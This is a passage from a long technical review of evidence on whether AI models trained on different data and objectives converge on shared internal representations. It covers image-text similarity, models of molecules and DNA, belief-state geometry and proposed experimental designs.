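The score expected by chance also falls as the collection grows. With ten neighbours among 15 million images, it is less than one in a million, so 0.008 is still thousands of times higher. But Koepke and colleagues found that most matches in the larger collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as one picture cropped in two slightly different ways. These matches are weak evidence of a shared structure.

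The score stayed stable as the collection grew when the neighbours were always the nearest 1 per cent of images. The two models therefore agree somewhat on which images are broadly similar, but hardly at all on which few are most similar.

The scoring method alone doesn't explain the drop. Up to a million images, the scores between two language models or two image models at most halved, while the score between an image model and a language model fell about fiftyfold for the single nearest neighbour. Brief captions weren't the main cause either, because descriptions of around 500 words, written by Google's Gemini, raised the scores but didn't stop them from falling.

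The sceptic's narrower claims still fail, because they predict no agreement between image models and language models at any scale. But the results also count against a strong form of the universal-structure claim, that the two kinds of model develop the same structure in detail.

### Many captions for one image

In the original experiment, each image had one caption. Koepke and colleagues also tested images with 11 generated captions each, and captions with 12 generated images each. Adding more of either lowered the scores, even when any caption of the right image counted as a match.

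This is mostly a problem with the score. If a collection has 12 pictures of a red bicycle for one caption, the nearest neighbours of each picture will be the other 11. The caption has no duplicates, so its nearest neighbours are captions of other things. The two lists of neighbours then differ even if both models represent bicycles in the same way. The score remained stable after an adjustment for this.

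### Broad categories and fine detail

Koepke and colleagues looked for the level of detail at which image and language models stop matching. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and gave each photograph a long description. They then ranked all pairs of photographs by distance in each model and correlated the rankings between models. Two image models from different families had a correlation of about 0.82. Agreement between image and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between image models.

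Much of the agreement was in a few broad directions. The correlation between DINOv2 and a language model was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three directions in which each model's representations varied most, and 0.55 when they kept all directions. Each type of model used the remaining directions consistently, so they weren't just noise.

The researchers conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently, though some of their figures do not fit this neatly. Within single classes, agreement between image and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement between image models, a higher share than across the whole collection. This could be because image models agree less with one another within classes, which would lower the baseline for the comparison.

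Missing information explains part of the gap. Longer descriptions improved the agreement, as we would expect if short captions leave out some of what the image model represents. But the improvement stopped once descriptions reached 100 to 250 words. The rest of the gap remains either because language can't express the remaining detail or because the two kinds of model give the same details different importance.

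### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models using the original Wikipedia images and found that the trend of better language models being more similar to image models levelled off among newer models. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity scores less accurately than guessing the average of those scores for every model. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common sense instead.

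Herbst and colleagues reply that the Wikipedia captions are too short and noisy to show the trend. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3 on photographs that people had described in detail. Models that did better on a broad knowledge test also agreed more with DINOv3. The correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia images. Cutting the descriptions to a tenth of their length only reduced it to 0.59, so what the captions describe seems to matter more than how long they are. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with agreement with DINOv3.

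The two studies are compatible. Herbst and colleagues looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 images, so their trend concerns broad similarity and doesn't show that better language models agree with image models on fine detail. Their best pairs of separately trained image and text models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP's own image and text networks scored with each other. Pairs of models of the same kind reached about 0.5.

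### A proof for models that learn from pairs

Balestriero and LeCun ask which kind of training would make image and text models agree. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn from pairs of inputs. Training minimises

**average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + Ω(f)**

where f is the network and x and x′ are a pair. The first term pulls the vectors of a pair together. The second, Ω(f), keeps the vectors spread out, because otherwise the network could give every input the same vector.

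Their theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states z, such as scenes. A function g turns each state into an image, another turns each state into a text, and neither gives two states the same result. The proof has four steps.

1. The image model receives each state only through g, so we can treat it as a function of the state, h(z) = f(g(z)). The same applies to the text model.
2. Written in terms of h, the training problem depends on which states the pairs join, and not on whether the inputs are images or text.
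3. If the image pairs and the text pairs join the same states equally often, both models are solving the same problem.
4. If that problem has only one solution up to a rotation, the two models agree up to a rotation.

Steps 3 and 4 have the conditions that are hard to meet. To meet the condition in step 3, Balestriero and LeCun propose training on "good views", such as two photographs or two captions of one scene. Li (2026) argues in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that training on such views can violate the condition in step 4. Suppose the world has three equally common states, and each model gives every state one number, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

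| State | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Wolf | 0 | −1.41 | 0.71 |
| Bus | −1.22 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

If both inputs in a pair always show the same state, their numbers never differ, so all three models are perfect solutions, even model B, which groups the dog with the bus. If some pairs combine a dog with a wolf, only model C (or its mirror image, with all the signs reversed) is still perfect. The theorem therefore requires pairs that combine different but related states, and the models learn those relations.

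The theorem doesn't establish where the relations come from. Dogs and wolves might be paired because they look alike, or because people tend to group them. The theorem also requires scenes to be equally common in images and text, which could happen because people photograph and write about the same things. So even if its conditions held exactly, the theorem would be compatible with the human-filter claim.

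Captions also leave out much of what an image shows, which violates another of the theorem's assumptions. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments fully meets the conditions. Li still accepts the experiments as evidence that the choice of pairs matters.

### The same captions with different objectives

Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction has a similar form to a JEPA, with the beginning of a text and its continuation as the pair. Both parts come from the same document, so they share the author's wording and style as well as the subject. A language model benefits from representing that style, which a photograph of the scene can't show. Two captions by different people describe the same scene in different styles. The researchers therefore expected next-token prediction to produce less agreement with image models, though their theorem doesn't prove this.

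They tested it on 29,000 photographs with five captions each. They trained text models of the same size on the captions and varied what the models had to learn from them. The table gives the text models' nearest-neighbour scores with two image models.

| Training objective for the text model | Image model trained on the same photographs | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Match different captions of one photograph | 0.062 | 0.232 |
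| Match different parts of one caption | 0.047 | 0.132 |
| Predict the next token, one caption at a time | 0.042 | 0.122 |
| Predict the next token, two captions of one photograph together | 0.043 | 0.132 |

Training to match captions produced nearly twice as much agreement with DINOv2 as training on next-token prediction. The objective therefore affects agreement even when the text stays the same, which is further evidence against the causal version of the sceptic's argument.

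The first row does use information that isn't in the text, namely which captions describe the same photograph. The model in the last row, which serves as a control, also received captions of the same photograph together, but it improved very little. So the extra information may be necessary, but it isn't enough by itself.

Larger experiments used the texts of up to 940 million web images. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained to match descriptions of the same image, scored 0.109 with DINOv2 after 21.6 million training samples. One trained on next-token prediction scored 0.111 after 900 million, about 42 times as many. But each sample for the first model contained three texts, so the second model trained on only about 14 times as many tokens. The researchers also didn't test the second model earlier in training, so it may have reached this score with fewer samples.

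After 900 million samples, the matching model scored 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times its size. The small model's training text included each image's original web text and two descriptions by a captioning system that uses CLIP to process the image, so this isn't a clean comparison between text-only models. In a smaller test, replacing these descriptions with a paraphrase made from text alone reduced the score from 0.107 to 0.060. The comparison between training objectives is more secure, because a next-token model of the same size, trained on the same texts, scored 0.111.

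Sharing an objective may also make models more alike. DINOv2, which was trained on crops of single photographs, was slightly more similar to an image model trained on crops of single video frames (0.144) than to one trained on different frames of the same video (0.132). Nearly all large language models are trained to predict the next token, so this shared objective could explain some of their similarity.

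### Photographs that people chose

These experiments don't rule out the human-filter claim, because people chose what to photograph. Image and text models agree most on broad categories, where we would expect the choices of photographers and writers to overlap most. But animals and vehicles also differ in ways that don't depend on who photographs them.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, used 50 dimensions to describe how each of 162 image models arranged about 22,000 photographs of objects, then measured how often each dimension recurred in other models. The dimensions that recurred most usually grouped objects by meaning, for example as animals or food. Differences in training data had little effect in most comparisons. Training with captions also had little effect, though that comparison included only nine models.

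The recurring dimensions also predicted which objects people judge to be similar. Training models further to match such judgments made eight out of nine of them more like other image models. This could happen because human choices shaped the photographs, or because people and models learned from the same visual world. The same dimensions predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques, which is some evidence for the second explanation because macaques don't take photographs. That evidence is limited because macaques are also primates, and the researchers showed them photographs of everyday human objects.

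In one check, Mahner and colleagues tested the models on photographs of objects in cluttered rooms, taken from varied viewpoints. The ranking of models by how widely their dimensions were shared was similar to the earlier one, with a correlation of 0.81. This makes it less likely that the result depends on people placing objects neatly in the centre of test photographs. But the models' training images were unchanged, so the check can't show whether human framing shaped what the models learned.

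Video from head-mounted cameras involves much less deliberate framing. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to compare what infants saw at home with what they heard at that moment, and found that the two matched infrequently. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) likewise found that speech in two collections of first-person video matched the picture much less well than captions match photographs in a standard collection. In captioned photographs, then, people over-represent moments when words and images agree.

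Neither study tests whether that contribution makes separately trained models alike. Head-camera video shows cups and dogs whether or not anyone mentions them, and an image model trained on it might still arrange them as a language model does. Researchers could test this by repeating Huh and colleagues' comparison with such a model, using randomly chosen frames that are described afterwards. The video would still reflect human influence, because the camera would follow a person around rooms that people had built and furnished. Footage from fixed cameras in a forest would remove more of that influence, but the comparison would then have to use animals, plants and weather.

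## Models trained on data no human wrote

Some models learn from data that no human wrote or photographed, such as the positions of atoms, sequences of DNA, or symbols that a computer generates by a random process. Their value as evidence about the role of human-written text depends on which other models they resemble and in what way. They may resemble only one another, or language models too. They may share content, meaning which things they represent as alike, or a mechanism, meaning how they use what came before to predict what comes next. For example, a DNA model and a language model have few subjects in common, but both might continue a repeated pattern in the same way.

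| What the models share | Only with each other | Also with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Compatible with the sceptic's view, since they may have learned from the same data | Evidence against the same-authors claim, for that content |
| Mechanism | Evidence that convergence doesn't require human text | Evidence that this mechanism doesn't require human text, but not about where language models' concepts come from |

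Shared content with language models would trouble the sceptic most, but only one of the studies below looks for it.

### Models of molecules and materials

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models. Most take the positions of a group of atoms and predict its energy and the forces acting on it. Others take molecules as strings of characters, or proteins as amino acid sequences or three-dimensional structures. The researchers ran samples of 50,000 structures through the models and compared their last hidden layers.

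Their main score is a local version of CKA that counts a pair of structures only if one is among the other's 25 nearest neighbours in both models, so width alone is unlikely to inflate it. They also used a global score based on the distances between all pairs of structures, an estimate of how many numbers it takes to describe each model's representations, and a measure of how well closeness in one model predicts closeness in another. The local and global scores mostly gave the same results about which models were alike.

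Models that take atomic positions as input were strongly aligned with each other. They were also somewhat aligned with models that take strings, although a string records which atoms are bonded and not where they are. The researchers explain that the small molecules in this test were all close to their most stable shapes, so the bonds captured most of the relevant information.

Models with lower errors in predicting the energy of materials were also more similar to the best model, Meta's UMA Medium. Shared training data could produce much of this trend. The test materials came from OMat24, a database on which UMA and many of the other models had trained. Training on OMat24 should lower a model's errors on these materials, and it could also make the model more similar to UMA. But the trend also appears within families of models trained on the same data, and this explanation doesn't account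 for that.

One exception was MACE-OFF, which predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little similarity to the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that it had learned a solution that works only for such molecules. This reasoning could become circular if every good model that fails to converge is reclassified as a poor one. But they have some independent support, because the model that the others converged with did much better than MACE-OFF on a broader chemistry benchmark.

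### When failing models look alike

The researchers then compared materials with large molecules from the OMol25 database. Most of the models that take atomic positions had trained on materials, but most had not trained on OMol25.

On the familiar materials, weak models differed from one another, and similarity between models depended more on training data than on architecture. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to models of a different design trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on another database. On the unfamiliar molecules, models clustered by architecture. Nearly all of them predicted energies poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. Their representations shared fewer nearest neighbours than on the materials, but their global similarity was higher.

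The result for familiar inputs resembles what the same-documents claim predicts for text, except that the models share databases instead of documents. The result for unfamiliar inputs shows that high similarity can mean that models have failed in the same way. Shared failure may also explain why Usama and Chang found that language models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that today's models "do not yet encode truly universal structure".

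### Language models given molecules

The comparison also included three general language models: a version of DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 30B and GPT OSS 20B. The researchers gave them molecules in SMILES, a notation in which ethanol is "CCO". The language models' representations strongly resembled those of chemistry models that read SMILES. Both groups' representations were about equally similar to those of models that take atomic positions.

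Among these studies, this result comes closest to showing shared content between models trained on human text and models trained without it. If a language model and a model trained on simulated atoms represent the same molecules as similar, the same-authors claim alone can't explain the match.

However, the SMILES notation may account for some of the agreement. Similar molecules often have similar strings, so even an untrained language model might place some of them close together. The study's random baseline took atomic positions as input, so it doesn't measure this effect. When the researchers gave the language models lists of atomic coordinates instead of SMILES strings, the representations were close to noise. So the language models seem to depend on a notation that chemists invented and explained in writing. When Qwen3 generated text from one of the SMILES prompts, it began by explaining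 what the symbols mean.

The agreement is still some evidence, because chemists designed SMILES to record which atoms are bonded, and those bonds exist whether or not anyone writes them down.

### A DNA model that learns from examples

Language models can pick up a rule from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. Some researchers have attributed this ability, called in-context learning, to special properties of human language, such as its many parallel phrases. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Evo 2, a model trained to predict the next letter of DNA.

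One study compared Evo 2 with Qwen3 on 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another. One rule reverses the string, so 01100000 becomes 00000110. The study replaced 0 and 1 with two randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo 2 and with random digits for Qwen3. If 0 is A and 1 is C, the example reads ACCAAAAA followed by AAAAACCA, and a third letter separates it from the next example. After the examples, the model had to apply the rule to a new string, and only an exact answer counted.

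| Examples in the prompt | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 15.0% | 21.6% | 28.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 14.0% | 20.6% | 25.5% | 33.8% |
| Evo 2, 1 billion parameters | 13.1% | 18.2% | 23.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 13.1% | 16.4% | 20.4% | 28.5% |

In both families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. The scores with one example mean little, because about a quarter of the correct answers were all zeros or all ones, and the models often guessed such strings. But a baseline that always guessed the most common output in the prompt did not improve with more examples, so the models must have learned something about how outputs depend on inputs.

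These figures don't show that Evo 2 is better at in-context learning than Qwen3, because long runs of a few repeated letters are normal in DNA and rare in text. Qwen3 copied a string correctly only 12.5 per cent of the time in this format, but it does so easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. It also did far better with actual zeros and ones, probably because it had seen such exercises in training.

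Evo 2 also learned from examples in a more natural task, classifying whether a stretch of human DNA was a promoter, a region where a cell starts copying a gene. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Evo 2's accuracy rose from 48.2 per cent with one labelled example to 68.6 per cent with 256. With 16 examples it was 63.6 per cent, and shuffling their labels reduced it to 50.2 per cent.

In-context learning therefore does not require human text. The result also makes it less likely that language models share this ability only because people wrote their training text. But genomes and prose both contain many repeats and recurring motifs, and Breslow and colleagues acknowledge that such shared properties could explain in-context learning in both cases.

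The result also does not establish that the two models work the same way inside. Seven rules were among the ten best for both models, but these were mostly simple rules that many mechanisms could handle. Qwen3 did better on some rules that require counting, and Evo 2 did better on rules that change every bit. With only eight trials per rule, one lucky answer raises a score by 12.5 points, so the differences for individual rules are uncertain. The researchers did not examine the models' internal circuits. Evo 2 also has a different architecture from Qwen3, using both attention and convolutions, which are another way to combine information from different positions in a sequence.

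### Predicting a model's geometry in advance

With simulated data, researchers know exactly what produced each sequence and can calculate what a good predictor would need to represent. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used such a calculation to predict a network's internal geometry before looking for it.

One of their processes, Mess3, is a hidden Markov model that emits the letters A, B and C. It has three hidden states, each with a different most likely letter. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits its state's most likely letter with probability 0.85 or each of the other two with probability 0.075.

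An observer sees only the letters, but can calculate how likely each hidden state is. These probabilities are the observer's belief state, which we can write as a list η. After a letter x, the new belief state is

**η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)**

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x. For the sequence AB, the calculation goes as follows.

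1. Before any letters, each state is equally likely, so the belief state is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).
2. The letter A has probability 0.85 in the first state and 0.075 in each of the others. After seeing it, the observer's belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).
3. The process may now move. The first state keeps 0.9 of its probability and gains 0.05 of the rest, which gives 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.773. The other two are now at 0.114 each.
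4. The letter B favours the second state. We multiply the three probabilities by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075, then divide by their sum. The result is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

The same steps give (0.97, 0.01, 0.01) for AA and (0.59, 0.36, 0.05) for BA. The order of the letters matters because the most recent letter gives more information about the current state.

Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Plotting the points for all short sequences produces a fractal, in which smaller copies of a pattern appear within larger ones. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that two contexts with nearby belief states lead to similar predictions about the whole future. Representing those contexts similarly can therefore help a network predict well.

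Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter, without giving it any information about the hidden states. They fitted a linear map from its 64 activations at each position to the three probabilities. The mapped activations formed the predicted fractal, including on data they had not used to fit the map. The fractal appeared gradually during training. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences before fitting, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

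In Mess3, the belief state can be calculated directly from the probabilities of the next letter, so the fractal might reflect only the network's next prediction. Results from a second process rule this out. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Once an observer knows where a group of three begins, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the observer must remember the first to predict the third. The distances between the network's representations closely followed those between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely followed those between next-bit probabilities (0.31). The researchers recovered this geometry only by combining all the layers.

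### The same geometry in different networks

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the predicted geometry in recurrent networks, including LSTMs, as well as transformers. Untrained networks fitted it poorly, so architecture alone doesn't produce it. An ordinary hidden Markov model would need infinitely many hidden states to describe one of the processes they used, but the mathematics of a single quantum bit describes it compactly. The networks were ordinary software, yet their activations matched the compact description.

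Different kinds of network developed the same structure from the same data, without any human text. By contrast, Fu and colleagues' LSTM failed to develop the Transformer's separable groups of numbers from the same web text. The kind of network may matter less when the process is simple enough for a small network to learn almost perfectly. The data don't determine everything even here. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so training must contribute to the linear form. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) links the intermediate steps towards this geometry to how attention works.

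Language models trained on ordinary text can develop the same kind of geometry within a single prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six released models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have been in the language models' training data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. At the best layer, a linear map recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

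The models also used this information. Their predictions stayed about as good when the researchers adjusted the relevant part of the activations to represent the correct belief state, but became much worse when they substituted an unrelated one. The study is limited because the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, and the smallest model gave weaker results. Qwen3.5-9B's final predictions were also typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses the last three to five letters.

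A small network trained only on simulated letters and a large one trained on human text can both keep track of hidden states as the same theory predicts. This is evidence that they share a mechanism, or at least a way of summarising the past, though they may calculate the summary differently.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) distinguishes belief-state geometry, the arrangement of the probabilities assigned to a variable's possible values, from concept geometry, the arrangement of the values themselves. Suppose a text leaves open whether an event took place in June or July. The belief state puts half the probability on each month. It would look the same if the choice were between June and December, because the corners of the predicted shape, one for each month, are all equally far apart. Most comparisons of language models measure concept geometry, such as whether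 June lies closer to July than to December. Belief-state geometry is therefore not evidence of shared concepts. The paper also argues that results from purely synthetic data may not carry over to natural language. Its experiment tests this by planting a hidden variable with eight values, arranged in a ring, in natural-looking text.

### How much people shaped each dataset

Someone who holds the human-filter claim will reply that people built the instruments, simulations and databases behind all these models. The strength of this reply depends on what people contributed to each dataset and whether it could produce the structure in question.

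| Data | What people decided | What people did not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated processes | Every probability | Nothing, apart from the random draws |
| Genomes | Which organisms to sequence | The order of the letters, apart from breeding and errors |
| Protein structures | Which proteins to study, and by which methods | How the proteins fold |
| Materials databases | Which structures to include, and how to approximate their energies | The physical laws that the calculations approximate |

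The reply is true of simulated processes, since people chose their probabilities, but it explains little. The theory would work equally well if a computer had drawn the probabilities at random, and there is no reason to think they have a different effect because a person chose them.

The reply is weakest for genomes, because evolution produced nearly all of the sequences before anyone could read them. According to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025), Evo 2 was trained on more than 128,000 genomes across all domains of life. People sequence some organisms far more often than others, and some DNA models are trained on a much narrower range of species. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) lists one trained only on plant reference genomes. These choices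 could affect which genes a model represents well, but it is hard to see how a preference for certain species would teach a model to infer a rule from examples.

Protein data is an intermediate case. The Protein Data Bank contains more than 200,000 experimentally determined structures, many of them from X-ray crystallography, which works only for proteins that form crystals. This selection may bias what models learn about proteins in general, but it doesn't determine the shape of any given protein.

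The reply is strongest for materials databases. OMat24 contains about 118 million structures, made by altering entries in an earlier database. Their energies come from density functional theory, which approximates quantum mechanics and requires someone to choose a formula for part of the energy. Models trained on energies from the same formula can learn the same errors, so the sceptic can name a specific human choice and predict its effect on the models. MACE-OFF, the exception among the accurate models, was trained on energies from a different kind of formula, as we would expect if the choice matters. But it was also trained on different molecules, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

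This matters most for the agreement between language models and models of atoms, which is the only evidence here of shared content. People devised both the notation that the language models read and the approximations that most of the atomic models learned from. But these human contributions differ, since an error in an energy formula has no obvious way of getting into a SMILES string. The only clear link between the notation and the calculations is that they describe the same molecules.

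## What a decisive test would have to show

Most experiments on convergence change either the data or the learner. If the models stay similar, the factor that was not changed may be responsible. A decisive test would have to change the data and the learner, both separately and together. It would also need data whose relation to the world the researchers control.

### Crossing data with learner

Suppose researchers train many pairs of models and score how similar the internal structure of the two models in each pair is. The two models can learn from the same documents, from different documents in one language, or from different languages, or one can learn from text and the other from data with no human author. Apart from their data, the models can differ only in random seed or also in architecture, such as a transformer and a recurrent network. These options give eight combinations, each with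 several pairs.

The table shows four of these combinations, with invented scores. Untrained models score 0.10 on the same inputs, which serves as the floor.

| | Same learner | Different learner |
|---|---|---|
| Same data | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Different data | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Changing the data lowers the score by 0.25 when the learner is the same and by 0.20 when it differs, an average of 0.225. Changing the learner lowers it by 0.10 when the data is the same and by 0.05 when it differs, an average of 0.075. In this example, the data matters three times as much as the learner. The top row also tests the claim that text alone determines structure, because the two scores in that row would be equal if the claim were true.

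Pairs that share neither data nor learner still score 0.40, which is 0.30 above the floor. The difference isn't an exact measure of what the models learned, but architecture and test inputs alone would not explain a gap that large.

The meaning of "different data" determines which versions of the sceptic's claim can explain the remaining 0.30. If the models learned from different documents or different languages, the two wider claims can explain it, but the same-documents claim can't. If one model learned from text and the other from photographs without captions, only the human-filter claim can. If one model learned from data about the same things that nobody wrote or selected, none of the three can.

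Existing data allow a rough version of the comparison between text and photographs. Shang and colleagues found that directional agreement for concepts averaged 0.91 between language models but was only 0.49 between language models and image models. However, some of the image models had learned from captions or human labels, and all 44 models were transformers.

The shared learner could also explain part of the remainder in each of these cases. Transformers and recurrent networks are both neural networks trained by gradient descent, which favours some structures whatever the data. Developers also kept the transformer design because it does well on human text, so the learner isn't fully independent of human data. The remainder is stronger evidence for the universal-structure claim when the learners differ more.

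### Seeds and performance

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained in small grid worlds, shows how to separate real effects from noise. It compares two network designs on the same 30 seeds, following a preregistered plan. It divides the variation in scores into parts due to the seed, the map, the combination of seed and map, and the randomness of a single evaluation. In a study of similarity, sets of test inputs would replace the maps.

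The number of pairs determines which effects researchers can detect. Suppose scores in the invented example vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each combination has five independent pairs. The average effects then have a standard error of about 0.02, so a learner effect of 0.075 is clear. The learner effect is 0.10 with the same data and 0.05 with different data, but five pairs are too few to detect that difference, because its standard error is about 0.045. Sixteen pairs per combination would reduce the standard error to 0.025, just enough to detect it.

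The models should also have learned their data about equally well. Otherwise, a low score may only show that one of them learned badly. Researchers can't compare raw losses across different kinds of data, since predicting one of four DNA letters is a different problem from predicting one of 50,000 tokens. For artificial data, where they can calculate the lowest possible loss L*, they could match models on

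**g = (L₀ − L) / (L₀ − L*)**

where L is the model's loss and L₀ is the loss of a predictor that knows only how common each token is. If L₀ is 5.0, L* is 2.0 and the model reaches 2.6, then g is 0.8. Nobody knows L* for natural text, so any matching there is approximate.

Models that perform equally well may also have memorised different amounts of their training data. In a comment on Margot Stakenborg's sceptical essay *An Ontology of Representations*, one researcher describes a network that reached 97 per cent accuracy on its training data by memorising it, but transferred nothing to new material. The same design reached only 43 per cent on a corpus too large to memorise, but learned concepts that did transfer. The report is informal, but it is a reason to use large corpora and few passes through them.

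Researchers would need to calibrate every combination separately, as Gröger and colleagues propose, because models of different widths have different null baselines.

### Text about an artificial world

This design can show that models stay similar when their training documents and learners differ. To find out whether the similarity comes from the world or from the people who write about it, researchers need to change one without changing the other. They can't do this with the real world, but they can build an artificial one and simulate authors who describe it.

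*Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (2026) describes two ways to make artificial languages. Researchers can alter a natural corpus by rule, which keeps the text realistic but also keeps many properties of the original language. Or they can generate a corpus from a grammar they write, which gives them more control but makes the text less realistic. Testing whether human authorship explains the similar structure requires the second method, because an altered corpus still contains what its human authors chose to say.

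The closest published experiment is in Park's *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026). Its world consists of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Seven geometric tasks generate training data from these coordinates, which the models are never given. A typical line is "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two numbered cities. Other tasks concern angles, areas or whether two lines cross.

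Park first trained a separate transformer on each task, and the models arranged the cities quite differently. Those trained on distances arranged them in threads, for example, and those trained on angles arranged them on a two-dimensional surface. Models trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, even when they had no task in common. Their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers.

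The tasks in this experiment resemble authors with different interests. The single-task models did not become similar just because they shared a world. This supports the sceptic, because their structure depended on the information about the world in their data. But models trained on several tasks each became similar even though they had no tasks in common and no human prose was involved. This supports Huh and colleagues' argument that learning more tasks leaves fewer possible representations.

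Park describes the support for their hypothesis as partial because they used only three seeds and a single architecture. Another useful control would be a second world with the same city numbers but with the coordinates shuffled among them. Models trained on the same tasks in the two worlds would share a format and a learner but no geography, so the similarity between them would provide a baseline.

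An artificial calendar would allow a more precise prediction. Karkada and colleagues found that the circle of months remains even when the statistics of how months co-occur with one another are removed, so the whole corpus would have to reflect the new calendar. The calendar could belong to an invented planet whose year alternates between two hot and two cold seasons. Each season might have a co-occurrence strength of 2 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and 1 with the opposite season, which has the same weather.

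| Pattern over the four seasons | Eigenvalue on Earth | Eigenvalue on the invented planet |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which form a square | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1), which pairs opposite seasons | 0 | 3 |

The theory predicts that models trained on text from Earth will arrange the four seasons in a square, in calendar order. For text from the invented planet, it predicts that the main division will separate the two hot seasons from the two cold ones. If models trained on that text still formed mainly a square, the square would come from the learner.

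Researchers could then keep the planet the same and change who writes about it. One model would learn from writers who describe the weather, a second from writers who describe a religious year with four festivals in a fixed order, and a third from simulated temperature readings, which have no author. If only the first model matched the third, the writers' interests would have determined which structure the text contained. This wouldn't refute the weaker version of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, in which models align only as far as their data contain the same information. Writers who report every temperature but divide the temperatures into unusual categories would be a harder test of that version, because their text would contain much of the same information as the readings.

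Text can also describe a consistent world that doesn't exist. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) found that the frequency with which cities are mentioned together in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit* predicts their longitude and latitude in Middle Earth. Finding a map inside a language model therefore shows that the text had spatial structure, which could come from a real place or from an author's imagination.

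Some existing corpora could be used to check that the method works. *SynthWorlds* (2025) provides matched documents about real and invented entities, with corresponding relations but different names, so that researchers can separate a model's reasoning from what it already knows. Models trained from scratch on larger corpora of this kind should have matching internal structure once researchers pair each real entity with its invented counterpart. If they didn't, a low similarity score elsewhere in the design would mean little.

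### Text that is consistently wrong

Training models on false text is another way to separate the influence of text from that of the world. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one condition, while in the other they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

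Such studies often check whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a single wrong one. Krestnikov shows that this is misleading. If an error can take ten forms, a model that only copies the frequencies in its training data gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. It then seems to prefer the truth. Krestnikov instead measured

**share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)**

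which is 50 per cent for a model with no preference. Against random errors, the largest of the first group of models (86 million parameters) had a share of 59 per cent. Against the consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent at every size, and closer to 50 when the two solutions had the same length. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters also showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule. When false solutions made up 60 per cent of the text, a model preferred them in 72 per cent of pairs.

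The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem. It left the correct solution with 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

A similar test replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs. Models trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true version in 46 to 49 per cent of pairs, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

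So a model trained only on text learns a consistent falsehood about as easily as the truth. That fits the sceptic's view that a language model learns about the world only through what people write. But Krestnikov measured the models' outputs, not their representations. The universal-structure claim also concerns models that have data about the same world, so it doesn't require a model to recognise false text as false.

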